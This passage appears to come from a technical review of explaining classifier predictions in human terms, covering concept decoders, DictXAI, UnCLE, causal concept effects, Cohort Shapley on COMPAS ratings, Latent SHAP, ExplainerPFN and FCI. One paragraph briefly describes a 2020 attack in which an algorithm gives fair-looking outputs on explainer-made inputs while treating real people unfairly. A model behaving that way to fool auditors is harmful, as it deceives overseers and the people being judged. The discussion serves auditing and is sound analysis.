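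The experiment on faces used STGAN, an image translator that edits labelled attributes of a photograph. The classifier predicted with 78.7% accuracy whether someone had labelled a celebrity attractive. Gender had the largest influence overall, followed by attributes such as age, glasses and blond hair. In the data, women were more than twice as likely as men to be labelled attractive. For one young man whom the classifier rated unattractive, being male counted towards that result and being young counted against it.

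Labelled attributes never describe a whole photograph, so de Mijolla and colleagues added a player called "unlabelled" to represent everything else in it. When this player is absent, the explainer switches to another person's photograph and edits that person's labelled attributes to match the required description. For a second man, whom the classifier rated attractive, the "unlabelled" player got much of the credit. The explanation shows that something outside the labelled attributes mattered, but doesn't identify it.

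Some edits were barely visible. Changing "young" hardly altered the first man's face but had a large effect on the prediction. De Mijolla and colleagues ran the classifier on a series of edited faces and concluded that the effect was real. But the same translator produced those faces, so the check can't show whether the classifier was responding to youthful features or to faint traces of the editing. A separate test was more reassuring, because "mouth slightly open" got most of the credit for a classifier trained to detect slightly open mouths.

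### Building an input from a dictionary

A decoder can also be simple addition. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, introduced DictXAI, which describes an input as a weighted sum of patterns from a fixed dictionary. The patterns, called atoms, have the same format as the input. To find the weights α, DictXAI uses sparse coding:

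$$\min_{\alpha}\;\frac12\Bigl\|x-\sum_{j}\alpha_j d_j\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|\alpha_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. Whatever the atoms fail to reproduce becomes an extra atom, the residual d₀, so all the parts sum to exactly x and the classifier's output for the sum is f(x). If the residual gets a high score, the dictionary does not capture something the classifier responds to.

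Removing an atom means subtracting its contribution from the input. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 5 and 3, and the atoms are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With λ = 0.1, the best code is 3 × (1, 1) + 1.9 × (1, 0), which leaves a residual of (0.1, 0). To remove the first atom, we subtract (3, 3) and query the classifier on (2, 0).

Now suppose f returns the second pixel's value. The atom (1, 1) gets a score of 3. The atom (0, 1) is the only one that matches what f measures, but it gets nothing because the code doesn't use it. The code 5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) also describes the image exactly and would give (0, 1) all the credit. Sparse coding selects the first code because its weights have a smaller total, regardless of f.

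Dictionaries can come from data, formulas or laboratory measurements. On handwritten digits, Schnake and colleagues compared 800 atoms learned from the images with about 10,000 Gabor filters, which are striped patches defined by properties such as position, angle and scale. The learned atoms reconstructed the images more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.017 compared with 0.032 for the Gabor filters. However, the learned atoms are pen-stroke fragments without names, whereas each Gabor filter has a known angle and position.

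DictXAI works with several scoring rules, which need different kinds of access:

| Rule | How it scores an atom | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | change in output when the atom alone is subtracted | queries |
| Shapley value sampling | average change over random orders of atoms | queries |
| Integrated gradients | accumulated gradients as all the weights grow from zero | gradients |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | share of the output passed back through the network's layers | weights and activations |

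The Shapley rule sets the weight of an absent atom to zero, so the game has a fixed baseline. Shapley values add up to f(x) minus the output for an all-zero input, not to f(x) as Schnake and colleagues write.

In their first application, they added a watermark to every training image of a 6, so that a classifier could learn to recognise the watermark instead of the digit. They then removed from the training images the atoms that overlapped most with the watermark, and trained a new classifier. On test images where the watermark appeared equally often on every digit, the new classifier's accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a classifier trained on clean images, for all three kinds of watermark they tried. Removing square patches ranked by Shapley values didn't help with two of the three. Because the experiment used a mask showing exactly where the watermark was, it shows that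 atoms can separate a watermark from a digit, but not that someone would have found the watermark from the scores.

The second application is stronger evidence that the scores are informative. A network classified ten-second heart recordings by the width of the QRS complex, the spike that occurs when the main chambers contract, with 95% accuracy. The dictionary contained 300,000 waveforms, and each recording could use at most 150 of them. Based on the scores, the network appeared to detect wide complexes and default to "narrow" when it detected none. If so, noise that hid the complexes should push predictions towards "narrow". Moderate noise did, although extreme noise reversed the effect. This explanation used LRP, which can't be run with only query access. Shapley sampling can, but with up to 150 players per recording it would take many queries.

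Subtraction makes the most sense when the parts of a signal add together. In a third application, the dictionary held 1,104 mass spectra from 23 microbes, and the inputs were spectra of mixed cultures. Subtracting a microbe's spectrum approximates a culture without that microbe, whereas a digit with a stroke subtracted may no longer be a digit. DictXAI requires inputs of a fixed size, so it can't handle raw text without further work, and the number of atoms it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the input.

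### Letting a generative model write the altered inputs

Large pretrained models can serve as decoders for text as well as images. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses them in a framework called UnCLE, which leaves existing explainers largely unchanged but replaces their players and masking. One model extracts concepts from the input, such as the objects in a photograph or "the plot is exciting" in a film review. The explainer chooses a mask over these concepts, a generative model produces an input that matches the mask, and the classifier returns its output for that input. The whole procedure works with query access.

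Besides KernelSHAP and LIME, UnCLE supports two explainers that produce rules instead of scores. Anchors looks for a set of conditions that is enough to keep the prediction the same, and LORE fits a decision tree to find changes that would reverse it.

A zero in an UnCLE mask means something different from a zero in de Mijolla and colleagues' game. When "exciting plot" is absent, the language model must write a sentence without that property, so the concept is false rather than unknown. This amounts to a fixed baseline in which every concept is missing. For photographs, the generator blends the chosen object into the background, much as an inpainting model would.

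Liu and colleagues checked whether the generated inputs had the required concepts, using other models as judges. For their main generators, between 94.7% and 98.1% of the inputs passed. But the check covers only the listed concepts. The prompt they print for text includes the concepts and a description of the dataset but not the original sentence, so length, tone and subject could all change along with the concept.

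A deletion test measured how much the predicted class's probability fell when the highest-ranked players were removed. With UnCLE, the average fall was about 15 percentage points larger for KernelSHAP and 16 points larger for LIME. Part of this gain may come from the size of the players, since removing a whole object usually takes away more of an image than removing a super-pixel. In a second test, UnCLE's version of KernelSHAP was 82–89% accurate at predicting whether the classifier would keep its label on altered inputs, compared with 66–85% for four other concept-based methods. Explaining an image took about 12 seconds with UnCLE instead of two.

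They also asked 18 graduate students to predict how an image classifier would respond to altered images. When students said the label would stay the same, they were right 72% of the time with UnCLE's Anchors rules and 64% with concept scores from another method. When they said it would change, they were right 97% of the time with LORE's rules and 83% with the scores. This suggests that rules are better than scores for this task. Both the rules and the scores used concepts, so the study doesn't show whether concepts are better than pixels.

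### When changing one concept changes others

If a person in a photograph were older, they might also have grey hair. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that the effect of age should therefore include the effect of grey hair. They combine a decoder with a causal model of how concepts affect one another, so changing one concept also changes the concepts it influences before the decoder produces an image.

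Instead of Shapley values, they calculate the probability that changing a concept would be enough to change the prediction. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a woman young. When the decoder makes her look older without adding grey hair or glasses, the label stays the same. When it also adds grey hair, glasses or both, the label changes to old. If the concepts are independent, making her older has no chance of changing the prediction. Under the causal model, the chance is 12.1%, the probability that she would also have had grey hair or glasses.

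| Change | Group | Causal model | Independent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young to old | the woman in the example | 12.1% | 0% |
| Young to old | everyone young and classified as young | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Adding makeup | young women without makeup, classified as unattractive | 41.0% | 35.3% |

The difference was small for age across the whole group and larger for makeup, which in their model affects whether a nose looks pointed and eyebrows look arched.

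Bjøru and colleagues have a good argument against treating concepts as independent. If "young" is the only term, its score includes every visible sign of age. If the vocabulary also lists hair colour, wrinkles and every other sign, changing "young" while holding the rest fixed doesn't change the image, so the effect of "young" is zero. Its total effect, which includes everything that age changes, is the same with either vocabulary. One could extend this to Shapley values by applying the causal fill-in rule to concepts instead of input features.

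This approach requires another set of assumptions. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to decide the direction of some causal links, and treated age and gender as independent, although they are correlated in the data. Their model also implies that about three-quarters of people would never go grey, because few celebrities in the dataset have grey hair. Even a correct causal graph and unlimited data often allow only a range of answers. For the woman in the example, the range was 12.1% to 13.8%, but for rare cases it can run from 0 to 100%.

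*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that avoids this uncertainty by generating its own data. Its three tasks are predicting violence against nurses, diagnosing diseases and screening job applicants. A known causal model produces the concepts, and GPT-4o turns them into text. To change an applicant's gender, for instance, the benchmark updates education and work experience wherever the causal model links them to gender, keeps all other sources of variation fixed, and has GPT-4o write the text again. The reference effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and new texts.

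They compared these effects with estimates from several methods. One method uses another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the text. Matching methods search existing texts for similar ones that have the new concept value, so they need no decoder. The table gives averages over three tasks and five classifiers. The best possible error is 0, and the best possible agreement on which changes matter more is 1.

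| Method | Error | Agreement on order |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Edits by language models did best on an earlier benchmark with counterfactuals written by people. Toker and colleagues suggest that those edits succeeded by resembling human edits, rather than by following the process that generates the text. But LIBERTy also favours matching to some extent, because the matched texts come from the same generator as the reference texts and Gemini's edits don't.

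Toker and colleagues also varied the instructions to Gemini on the job-applicant task. In principle, the best instruction should hold gender's causes fixed and let the concepts it influences vary. They write that this version performed best, but by their figures Gemini did better when told to keep every other concept the same, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an agreement of 0.58 instead of 0.54. Letting other concepts vary may help only if the editor changes them in the right way.

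The version an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a screening system reacts to gender itself should change gender and leave work experience alone. Finding out whether an applicant would have fared differently as a man also requires deciding how the applicant's work experience would have differed.

### Credit that belongs to the decoder

A faulty decoder can shift credit from one term to another. Suppose a classifier responds only to apparent age, returning 0.9 for faces that look young and 0.3 for others. The players are "young" and "smiling", the instance has both, and any concept left out of a coalition is set to false. The faulty decoder makes a face look old whenever it removes the smile, whereas a faithful one changes only what the description specifies.

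| Coalition | v(S), faithful decoder | v(S), faulty decoder |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {young} | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| {smiling} | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {young, smiling} | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the faithful decoder, "young" scores 0.6 and "smiling" scores 0, while with the faulty one each scores 0.3. The classifier and the sum of the scores are the same in both cases.

Bjøru and colleagues describe a similar fault in StarGAN, the image translator they used. It learned age as a choice between young and old, so it can make someone near the boundary look younger even when the instructions leave age unchanged. If the classifier's label then changes, the explanation may attribute this to whichever concept the user did change. Poor image quality may also change the label. Changing hair colour to grey was enough to turn 31.8% of "young" predictions into "old", but the grey-haired images were visibly worse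 than the others, and they acknowledge that this may have contributed to one of their results.

Decoders can also learn the same false associations as the classifier, especially when both learn from the same data. If grey hair is missing from the vocabulary, a decoder may add it whenever it makes someone older, and the explanation will attribute grey hair's effect to "young". In some of UnCLE's text experiments, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, classified the text and wrote the altered sentences.

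A second decoder can help expose such faults. Liu and colleagues replaced their image generator and found that the accuracy of UnCLE's explanations barely changed, from 91.6% to 91.4%. They didn't report whether individual concepts kept the same scores, which would be a more direct test. Separate detectors can also be run on the decoded images, for example to check that removing a smile leaves apparent age unchanged. These checks cover only the properties someone thought to test, and the classifier may respond to others.

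## Explaining in other terms from observed predictions alone

An explainer doesn't need a decoder if someone has recorded the terms of the explanation alongside the classifier's outputs. Suppose an auditor has a table with one row per applicant, listing some facts about the applicant and the number the classifier returned. The facts can come from anywhere, such as a survey or a person who labels photographs, and the classifier may never have received them. If Z is the description of a random case and z(x) is the description of the instance, the auditor can define

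$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid Z_S=z_S(x)\bigr]$$

This is the average output for cases that match the instance on the terms in S. Estimating it takes no new queries, because every output in the average belongs to a real input and is already in the table. If Z is the list of the classifier's own inputs, the formula is the conditional fill-in rule.

### What the chosen terms leave unexplained

Suppose the auditor of the lender's classifier knows only who owns a home. The average output is 0.5 for all ten applicants and 0.8 for the five homeowners, so home ownership scores 0.3. But the applicant's output is 1. The other 0.2 is a remainder that this explanation language can't express, because it doesn't distinguish the applicant from the homeowner whom the classifier refused. In general,

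$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Z=z(x)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}_{\text{sum of the scores}}+\underbrace{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Z=z(x)]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The same approval has a different remainder in each language:

| Terms in the language | Scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whether income and home ownership differ | 0 | 0.5 |
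| Income and home ownership | 0.35 and 0.15 | 0 |

Remainders always average zero across a dataset. For the five homeowners, they are 0.2 four times and −0.8 once. Dividing the average squared remainder by the variance of the outputs gives the share of the variation that a language cannot explain. With home ownership alone, that share is 0.16/0.25, or 64% of the variation in the lender's decisions.

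### Cohort Shapley

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, describe a method called Cohort Shapley that estimates these averages directly from records:

1. For each term, decide which values count as similar to the instance's value.
2. For each coalition S, collect all the records that are similar to the instance on every term in S. These records are the cohort. For the empty coalition, the cohort is the whole dataset.
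3. Average the recorded outputs in the cohort to get v(S).
4. Calculate Shapley values from these averages.

No cohort is ever empty, because the instance belongs to all of its own cohorts.

One of their examples has three yes/no features and a model that returns x₁ − 2x₂. The data contain one record of every combination except (1, 1, 0), which is impossible. The instance being explained is (0, 0, 0), with an output of 0.

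| Terms that must match | Outputs in the cohort | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, −2, −2, 1, 1, −1 | −3/7 |
| x₁ | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −1 |
| x₂ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 0, −2, 1 | −1/3 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0, 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0, −2 | −1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

The model doesn't use x₃, but learning that x₃ = 0 raises the average from −3/7 to −1/3, a difference of 2/21. Learning x₃ when x₁, x₂ or both are already known changes nothing. The first contribution has a weight of 1/3, so x₃ scores 2/63, or about 0.03. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are about −0.55 and 0.95. If the eighth combination were possible and as common as the others, x₃ would be independent of the other features and score 0.

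A second model in the example returns 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for everything else. Its output is 0 for every real record, so Cohort Shapley gives all three features a score of 0. The marginal rule would change x₃ to 0 in the record (1, 1, 1) and query the model on the impossible combination. It gives x₃ a score of 1/21 and each of the other features −1/42, so it attributes influence to features that make no difference to the output on real records.

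This difference matters when a developer has something to hide. Mase and colleagues cite a 2020 attack on LIME and SHAP in which an algorithm makes unfair predictions for real people but different ones for the mixed inputs that explainers create, so it looks fair. The attack doesn't work on a method that uses only real cases, though a dishonest company could still choose which records to hand over.

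### Small cohorts and the choice of similarity

Each extra term shrinks the cohorts. With 5,000 records and ten independent yes/no terms that are each true half the time, only about five records match an instance on all ten. If the outputs are 0 or 1 and equally common, an average over five records has a standard error of about 0.22, which is larger than many of the scores computed from such averages.

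Very small cohorts also make the remainder misleading. A phone number would identify the loan applicant, as the unusual age did in the RelShap example, so on its own it would score 0.5 and leave no remainder. One safeguard is to exclude the instance's own output from its cohorts and check how well the cohort averages predict that output.

Coarser definitions of similarity give larger cohorts. For age, similar could mean within two years of the instance or in the same range, such as 25 to 45. Under the first definition, 30 is similar to 32 and 32 is similar to 34, but 30 is not similar to 34. Ranges avoid this inconsistency, but they put people just either side of a boundary in different groups. Wide ranges also leave a larger remainder, because v for the full coalition averages over people who may have very different ages.

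Mase and colleagues cite statistical work that found little benefit from using more than about five ranges, or about ten when the relationship is mildly curved. Those results come from other problems, so they are only a rough guide. Someone could also choose the boundaries to get a preferred answer, as Hwang and colleagues did when they optimised age ranges to hide the importance of age.

Mase and colleagues accept that asking a person to define similarity is a burden. They still prefer this to estimating the averages with another black box, such as Frye and colleagues' autoencoder, because anyone can see from the definition whom a defendant or loan applicant is being compared with. People can also debate the definition one term at a time.

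### Race and the COMPAS risk scores

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, and race is not one of its inputs. A 2016 investigation published COMPAS ratings for defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with their race, sex, age, number of prior arrests, type of charge, and whether they were arrested again within two years.

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, analysed 5,278 Black and White defendants from this dataset. They counted a rating in the top six of the ten risk groups as a prediction of 1. They split prior arrests into five groups, age into three and each of the other terms into two, which gives 120 possible descriptions and an average of about 44 defendants per description. The 32 coalitions were few enough to evaluate exactly.

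Since the method requires only a column of numbers, they could also apply it to actual rearrests and to the prediction errors. The average scores for race were:

| What the scores explain | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.067 | −0.101 |
| Actual rearrest | 0.032 | −0.048 |
| Rearrest minus prediction | −0.035 | 0.054 |

For COMPAS's prediction, race had a positive score for every Black defendant and a negative score for every White defendant. The average scores for all five terms add up to 0.098 for Black defendants and −0.148 for White defendants, so COMPAS predicted reoffending about 25 percentage points more often for Black defendants. Race accounts for about 17 of those points.

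Race's score of 17 points is an average over every order in which the five terms can join. When race joins first, it gets credit for the entire gap between the groups, including any part that reflects prior arrests or age. When it joins last, it gets credit only for the gap among defendants who match on the other four terms. The score therefore does not mean that race had an effect of 17 points inside COMPAS.

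The last row of the table explains COMPAS's errors, measured as rearrest minus prediction. This difference is 1 when COMPAS fails to predict a rearrest, −1 when it wrongly predicts one, and 0 when it is right. By the additivity axiom, the scores for the errors equal the scores for rearrest minus the scores for the prediction, apart from rounding. The error scores suggest that COMPAS overestimated risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for White ones. The average score for sex among women was even larger in magnitude, at −0.083, because COMPAS overestimated their risk by even more.

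Mase and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the scores with a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every defendant a random weight, recalculates the scores, and repeats this 1,000 times to see how much the scores vary. The weights are never zero, so a defendant never drops out of their own cohort, and the method works for individuals as well as groups. Race's average score for the errors was significantly below zero for Black defendants and above zero for White defendants, including when men and women were analyzed separately. Scores for a single defendant were much less certain.

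Mase and colleagues do not judge whether COMPAS is fair. COMPAS uses more variables than the dataset contains, and they warn that including a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects. They also report that Rudin and colleagues found no evidence that the ratings depend on race except through age and criminal history. Both findings can be true, because Cohort Shapley measures what can be learned about a rating from race, while Rudin's team asked how COMPAS produces the rating.

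### Estimating outputs from similar descriptions

Cohorts are impractical for a vocabulary like the 39 labels available for celebrity photographs, which allow about 550 billion combinations. Latent SHAP, the method Bitton and colleagues developed to score terms like "smiling", estimates the output for a description from the outputs for similar ones. It has eight phases:

1. Draw a set of background inputs.
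2. Describe each of them in the chosen terms, using a vocabulary map.
3. Mix the instance with the background, once by combining raw inputs such as pixels and once by combining descriptions.
4. Query the classifier on the mixed raw inputs and describe these inputs too, to build a collection of descriptions with known outputs.
5. Measure how close each mixed description from phase 3 is to each description in the collection.
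6. Estimate the output for each mixed description as a weighted average of the known outputs, with closer descriptions counting more.
7. Average the estimates for each coalition to get v(S).
8. Fit a weighted regression, as KernelSHAP does, and use its coefficients as scores.

The method interpolates predictions in the new vocabulary, so it assumes that inputs with similar descriptions get similar outputs. This is reasonable if the labels cover everything the classifier responds to. But if the classifier responds to lighting and no label describes it, two faces with identical labels can get very different outputs, and the interpolation will average them.

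Latent SHAP avoids the decoder but still needs query access. Phase 4 submits mixtures of different people's pixels to the classifier, so it has the usual problem with off-distribution inputs. The vocabulary map must also be applied to these mixtures, and may describe them badly. One could instead build the collection from the classifier's recorded outputs for real photographs, which would require no new queries.

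Unlike Cohort Shapley, Latent SHAP applies the marginal rule to descriptions. It can therefore require the output for a combination that no real face has, such as a bald person with blond hair. The interpolation still returns a number, however distant the nearest description is, because its weights always add up to 1.

The formulas in the preprint also look wrong in two places. In phase 6, a softmax function turns closeness scores between 0 and 1 into weights. As printed, the formula can give the closest description at most e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the most distant one. Suppose one of 100 descriptions in the collection matches perfectly and has an output of 0.9, while the other 99 are very different and have outputs of 0.1. The estimate is then about 0.12, even though the collection contains the right answer.

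In phase 8, the printed regression weight for a coalition of s out of n terms is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. This is the weight from the subset form of the Shapley formula, not the Shapley kernel. With four terms, the two compare as follows:

| Coalition size | Shapley kernel | Printed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A regression with the printed weights doesn't generally return Shapley values. The formula may be a misprint, since Bitton and colleagues give the same one when they describe ordinary KernelSHAP.

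### How well Latent SHAP works

Bitton and colleagues tested the method using a vocabulary with a known mapping back to the inputs, so that KernelSHAP could compute reference scores. They generated artificial data with eight features and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the sum of the first four exceeded the sum of the last four. The vocabulary consisted of the eight principal components, which are weighted sums of the features that together preserve all the information.

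With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity between Latent SHAP's scores and the reference scores was 0.93, where 1 means the two lists have the same proportions. With noise of up to about 15% of each component's standard deviation added to the descriptions, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.90, provided the background set had more than 100 examples. A simpler approach, which calculates scores for the original features and then converts those scores into the new terms, did very poorly.

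This was an easy test because the classifier was close to linear and the vocabulary lost no information, so there was no remainder. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the scores, so it wouldn't detect the shrinkage that the printed softmax would cause.

No reference scores were available for the celebrity photographs. Bitton and colleagues trained one network to predict attractiveness and another to predict the other 39 labels. Their F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms, were 78.5% and 82.7% respectively. "Heavy makeup" tended to raise the attractiveness score and "male" to lower it, which matches the correlations in the data. Bitton and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations make sense, but a method that only picked up correlations would produce the same pattern whether or not the classifier responded to makeup.

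The scores also depended on the background set. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" had the seventh-largest score (−0.04) with 50 background examples but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

The journal version, *Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025), adds a second controlled test on dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes. It also applies the method to language and cybersecurity, where the terms cannot be mapped exactly back to the inputs.

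### Predicting Shapley values without queries

In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) go further and estimate ordinary SHAP scores from a table of inputs and predictions, without querying the classifier. They acknowledge that this problem has no unique answer. If income and home ownership always matched, a classifier that used only income and one that used only home ownership would produce identical tables. Yet their marginal scores for income and home ownership would be (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), respectively.

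ExplainerPFN estimates SHAP scores using patterns learned from many artificial examples. To create each example, Fonseca and Stoyanovich generated a dataset from a random causal graph, trained a small neural network on it, and calculated the network's SHAP scores. They then trained a model related to TabPFN to predict those scores from the inputs and outputs alone. For a new table, the model returns the average of the scores that are plausible given its training. If two features match and there is no reason to favour either, the best estimate would be 0.25 each, although neither classifier has those scores.

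ExplainerPFN was tested on random forests trained on 11 real datasets. Its correlation with the forests' SHAP scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. For comparison, other models were trained on two to ten correct explanations for each dataset. ExplainerPFN beat all of these models on three datasets, but on another its correlation was 0.40, while a model trained on four correct explanations reached 0.85. When even a few real explanations are available, it is probably better to use them.

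A low correlation means the scores are a poor guide to the particular classifier that made the decisions, though they aren't necessarily a bad guess, since several sets of scores may fit the same table. In a test on health insurance data from Alabama, where the correlation was 0.32, the scores for education and income followed SHAP's closely, while those for age were much too large. Fonseca and Stoyanovich say the method is better at ranking features than at estimating the size of their scores, and gets worse as the number of features grows.

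ExplainerPFN was also trained on examples whose columns were the network's inputs. Its tests do not show how it would handle terms that were not inputs, such as race in the COMPAS data.

### Association with a prediction is not use by the classifier

The main objection to all these methods is that a term can get a high score without affecting the classifier, as home ownership does in the loan example. An applicant who bought a home because of that score would still be refused. Mase and colleagues agree that relying on such a score would be a bad idea for someone trying to qualify for a loan.

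They reply that Cohort Shapley answers a different question. It measures whether learning a fact about someone is informative about their prediction, which can be exactly what an auditor wants to know when checking fairness. The lender's classifier has no column for sex, so the marginal rule always gives sex a score of 0, but Cohort Shapley could still show whether women get fewer approvals.

This is a good defence of the method as a way to detect disparities, but the size of a score depends on the other terms in the language. Home ownership's score falls from 0.3 to 0.15 when the auditor adds income, much as adding a duplicate feature in Kumar and colleagues' example reduced the original's score.

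A small remainder doesn't show that the classifier uses the terms in the description. Suppose a lender's classifier approves only applicants with high incomes. If every homeowner had a high income and nobody else did, home ownership alone would explain its decisions perfectly, even though the classifier never used it. A large remainder is more informative because it shows that the classifier's output depends on something the description leaves out.

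Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, try to separate the terms a classifier responds to from those merely associated with its output. Suppose a disease causes both a shadow on the lung and an enlarged heart, and a classifier of X-rays responds only to the shadow. Both signs will be associated with the classifier's output. But among X-rays that all have the shadow, or all lack it, heart size will no longer help predict the output.

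The approach uses the FCI algorithm to look for patterns like this. FCI starts with links between all pairs of variables, including the classifier's output, and removes a link if the two variables are independent when some set of other variables is held fixed. It then infers what it can about the direction of the remaining links. An ordinary arrow means one variable affects the other, a double-headed arrow means they share an unrecorded cause, and a circle at the end of a link means the data are not enough to determine which relationship holds.

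An explanation in other terms must allow for unrecorded causes because, unlike a list of the classifier's own inputs, a list of terms like "enlarged heart" may not include everything that matters. Sani and colleagues show that even Shapley values that take account of causes can fail when the list is incomplete. In their example, the output includes the product of two terms, and the first term is at its average value. The first term's correct score is minus half the product's coefficient times the covariance of the two terms. If the analyst leaves out the second term, the first scores 0, even though the classifier responds to it.

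Sani and colleagues applied their approach to labelled bird photographs and chest X-rays. The approach complements Shapley values because it produces a graph of which terms affect the output, instead of a share of credit for one prediction. An analyst could use the graph to check whether a term with a high Shapley value has any causal path to the output.

FCI relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not by coincidence. The loan example violates this assumption because income and approval always match, so once either is fixed, home ownership adds no information about the other. From the ten records alone, the algorithm can't determine whether home ownership is linked to income or to the lender's decision.

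Someone with query access can show that the classifier ignores home ownership by submitting just four applications, one for each combination of income and home ownership.
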